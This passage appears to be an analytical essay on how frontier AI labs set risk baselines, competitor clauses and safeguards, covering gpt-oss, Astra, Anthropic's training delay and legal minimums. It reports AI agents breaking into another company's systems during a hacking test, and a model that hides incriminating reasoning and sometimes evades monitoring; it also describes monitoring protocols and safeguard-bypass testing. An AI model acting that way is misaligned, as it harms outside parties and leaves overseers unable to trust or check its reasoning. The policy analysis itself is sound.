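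Outsiders would struggle to notice this because labs use different baselines, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Nobody can add up marginal risks measured from different starting points. Alaga and Chen recommend that labs at least state which kind of baseline they use, and that they prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

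Drift could also change what people regard as normal. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing new models with earlier AI, rather than with people or other tools, encourages labs to treat growing danger as acceptable progress. A lab that fixed its risk tolerance in advance would be less vulnerable to this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises OpenAI's framework because its competitor clause makes the amount of risk OpenAI will tolerate depend on other companies.

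### The case for comparing with competitors

The Frontier Model Forum argues that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful lab while less careful ones carry on, and that a lab might be unable to maintain it without industry-wide standards. A weaker promise that a lab will keep may protect the public more than a stronger one it will abandon under pressure.

A fixed baseline can also become outdated for reasons unrelated to AI. If cheaper laboratory equipment made some attack easier, a lab using a 2023 baseline could misjudge how much an AI model now contributes. A lab deciding where to spend its safety budget needs to know what its safeguards achieve under current conditions.

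The argument is strongest when safeguards hinder people who are trying to prevent harm. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, because the model can find and exploit software flaws. It acknowledged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems. If attackers could already get equally good help from a model without safeguards, the checks would mostly hold back the defenders.

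A lab can help defenders without weakening its safeguards for everyone. In a plan for cybersecurity, OpenAI predicted that advanced hacking ability would soon spread beyond a few American labs, and argued for giving trusted defenders wider access to AI tools. It planned to offer Astra's advanced abilities to a small group of testers first and to more defenders later. If a competitor released a model carelessly, a lab would have good reason to admit defenders faster, but much less reason to stop checking who they are.

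Comparisons can also raise standards if labs measure themselves against careful competitors. European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Ziosi and colleagues explain that it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If AI labs had to match the most careful comparable lab in this way, one lab's improvement would raise the standard for the rest. The existing clauses instead let the least careful comparable lab lower the standard.

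The Frontier Model Forum suggests a middle option, in which labs commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information for others to do the same. The effect would depend on whether that standard meant the safeguards of the best lab, the average lab or the worst.

### When OpenAI cited other companies' models

In one documented case, competitors' models contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI released the two models openly, so it could not monitor how people used them or withdraw them later. Before the release, OpenAI tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger one.

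OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that testers tried to bring the model up to the "High" danger level for biology, chemistry or cyberattacks, as an attacker might, and that OpenAI's advisory group concluded they had not succeeded. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to matching even the version its testers had modified.

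The second answer is a comparison with competitors, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), working at OpenAI, write in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these results "contributed to our decision to release the model". They gave the comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because OpenAI would have no effective way to intervene after release.

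That reasoning is open to question. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasises that any mistake is also permanent, because it is difficult to intervene after a release. If OpenAI had misjudged the competitors' models, it could not have taken gpt-oss back.

The release was still far from a race to the bottom. The model stayed below the High level, a threshold that didn't depend on competitors, so OpenAI didn't need to use its competitor clause. The comparison was also cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues did not modify the other open models as they had modified gpt-oss, and so probably underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make them.

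The case does show how standards might drift gradually. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability. In tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, the modified gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher on average than a DeepSeek model with web access. Other developers can now include gpt-oss in their baselines. If each of the next five open models improved on the one before by a similar amount, the total increase would be 15 to 25 points, though no single step would look large.

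Other decisions of this kind may be harder to see. OpenAI must announce when it uses the competitor clause, but this duty does not cover comparisons its advisory group makes when it first judges a model's safeguards. A shortage of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that standards are not drifting.

### When labs strengthened their safeguards

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development.

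A security failure added to the pressure. During an earlier test of hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's systems, which OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

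OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous. It now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models could use tools, for example to run code. Automated systems examine a model's reasoning and actions, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that this added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitored.

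OpenAI made these expensive changes because of its own incident and a fixed danger threshold. Its framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, even if the company does not plan to release it. Such a model is dangerous inside OpenAI no matter how careless a competitor is.

But the episode did not really test the competitor clause. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level, and Moonshot's openly released Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models, so OpenAI would have struggled to argue that Astra added little. The harder test will come when a competitor releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards.

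Stronger safeguards also don't necessarily mean less risk. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its protections against hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The share that succeeded fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. If each success with Astra could do more than five times as much damage, the total risk would still have risen. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had described the safeguards for Sol's launch as "our most robust yet", which compared them with OpenAI's earlier safeguards rather than with the danger.

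One safeguard, monitoring models' written reasoning, became less reliable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI's testers instructed it to. Each check could therefore miss more, although OpenAI was monitoring more of its models' activity.

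Anthropic held back in November 2026 for a different reason. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and its protection against theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no security or safety incident prompted the decision.

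Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. The racing models predict that a lab in this position will be reluctant to slow down. Anthropic doesn't promise in its current policy to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, so it did more than the policy required.

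The delay may set Anthropic back less than it appears to, since the company can continue smaller experiments and may recover some of the time later. The delay also came in the same month as the public statement calling Anthropic unsafe, so criticism may have influenced the company. If it did, the delay would be no less useful, and it would suggest that a reputation for safety can raise a lab's standards when critics hold the lab to it.

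So both labs weakened their written commitments but later took more precautions. Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause in February, then voluntarily delayed training in November. OpenAI added a competitor clause in 2025, then strengthened its protections against hacking with each major launch from February 2026. A written exception makes it easier for a lab to lower its standards, but the lab might not use it while customers, critics or its own accidents give it reason to keep them.

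### Can a careful lab pull the others up?

Amodei argues that competition can improve safety, in what Anthropic calls a "Race to the Top". In this account, Anthropic shows that a careful practice is possible, and competitors then adopt it because customers, journalists or job candidates ask for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei on how this works in recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few have done this, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

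Contrast could plausibly raise standards this way, because every lab values a small number of researchers who can understand differences that most customers cannot. But the evidence is Amodei's recollection, and Mowshowitz points out that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about a practice to impress Anthropic. Competitors could then copy whatever is popular with applicants rather than what reduces the most risk.

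Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic is racing to build more powerful AI, which encourages competitors to speed up as well as to be careful. If even the best lab's standards are inadequate, a race to the top could make labs' safety standards more alike while leaving all of the labs too dangerous.

### Does the law set a minimum?

In some dangerous industries, a public authority decides how much risk is acceptable, and the limit does not rise when one company becomes careless. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable.

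Regulators could not easily write the same kind of rule for AI. Aviation has long records of accidents and failed parts, while nobody has comparable data on AI escaping human control. AI labs therefore use a model's abilities as a rough substitute for risk. A legal minimum might have to specify safeguards or test results instead of a probability of disaster.

The EU's Code of Practice expects companies to define acceptable risk and to leave a safety margin for errors in their assessments. If the risk is unacceptable, they should add safeguards, stop the release or withdraw the model. But each company has a large say in what counts as acceptable, and it remains unclear how far it may take competitors into account.

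American state law relies more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but it does not set how safe a model must be. New York's amended RAISE Act is similar. A lab can comply with such a law by following its own framework, including any exception that applies when competitors are careless.

Disclosure still makes sudden drift harder to hide. Under the Californian law, a developer that substantially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change. Critics can then respond, and a lab that breaks its published promises can face a penalty. But the law lets a lab publicly replace a strict promise with a weaker one, and it may not reveal gradual drift if the baseline moves while the framework's wording stays the same.

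Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which mainly means that states should remain free to pass stricter laws. Such a federal law could still require only disclosure. Some of Amodei's other proposals would do more. Mowshowitz lists mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. The last would constrain a lab whatever its competitors did.

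Liability could also set a minimum safety standard. Amodei argues that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed AI regulations. However, courts often consider normal industry practice when they decide what care is reasonable. They don't have to accept that practice as good enough, but if every lab had weakened the same safeguard, a victim could find it harder to show that one of them was negligent.
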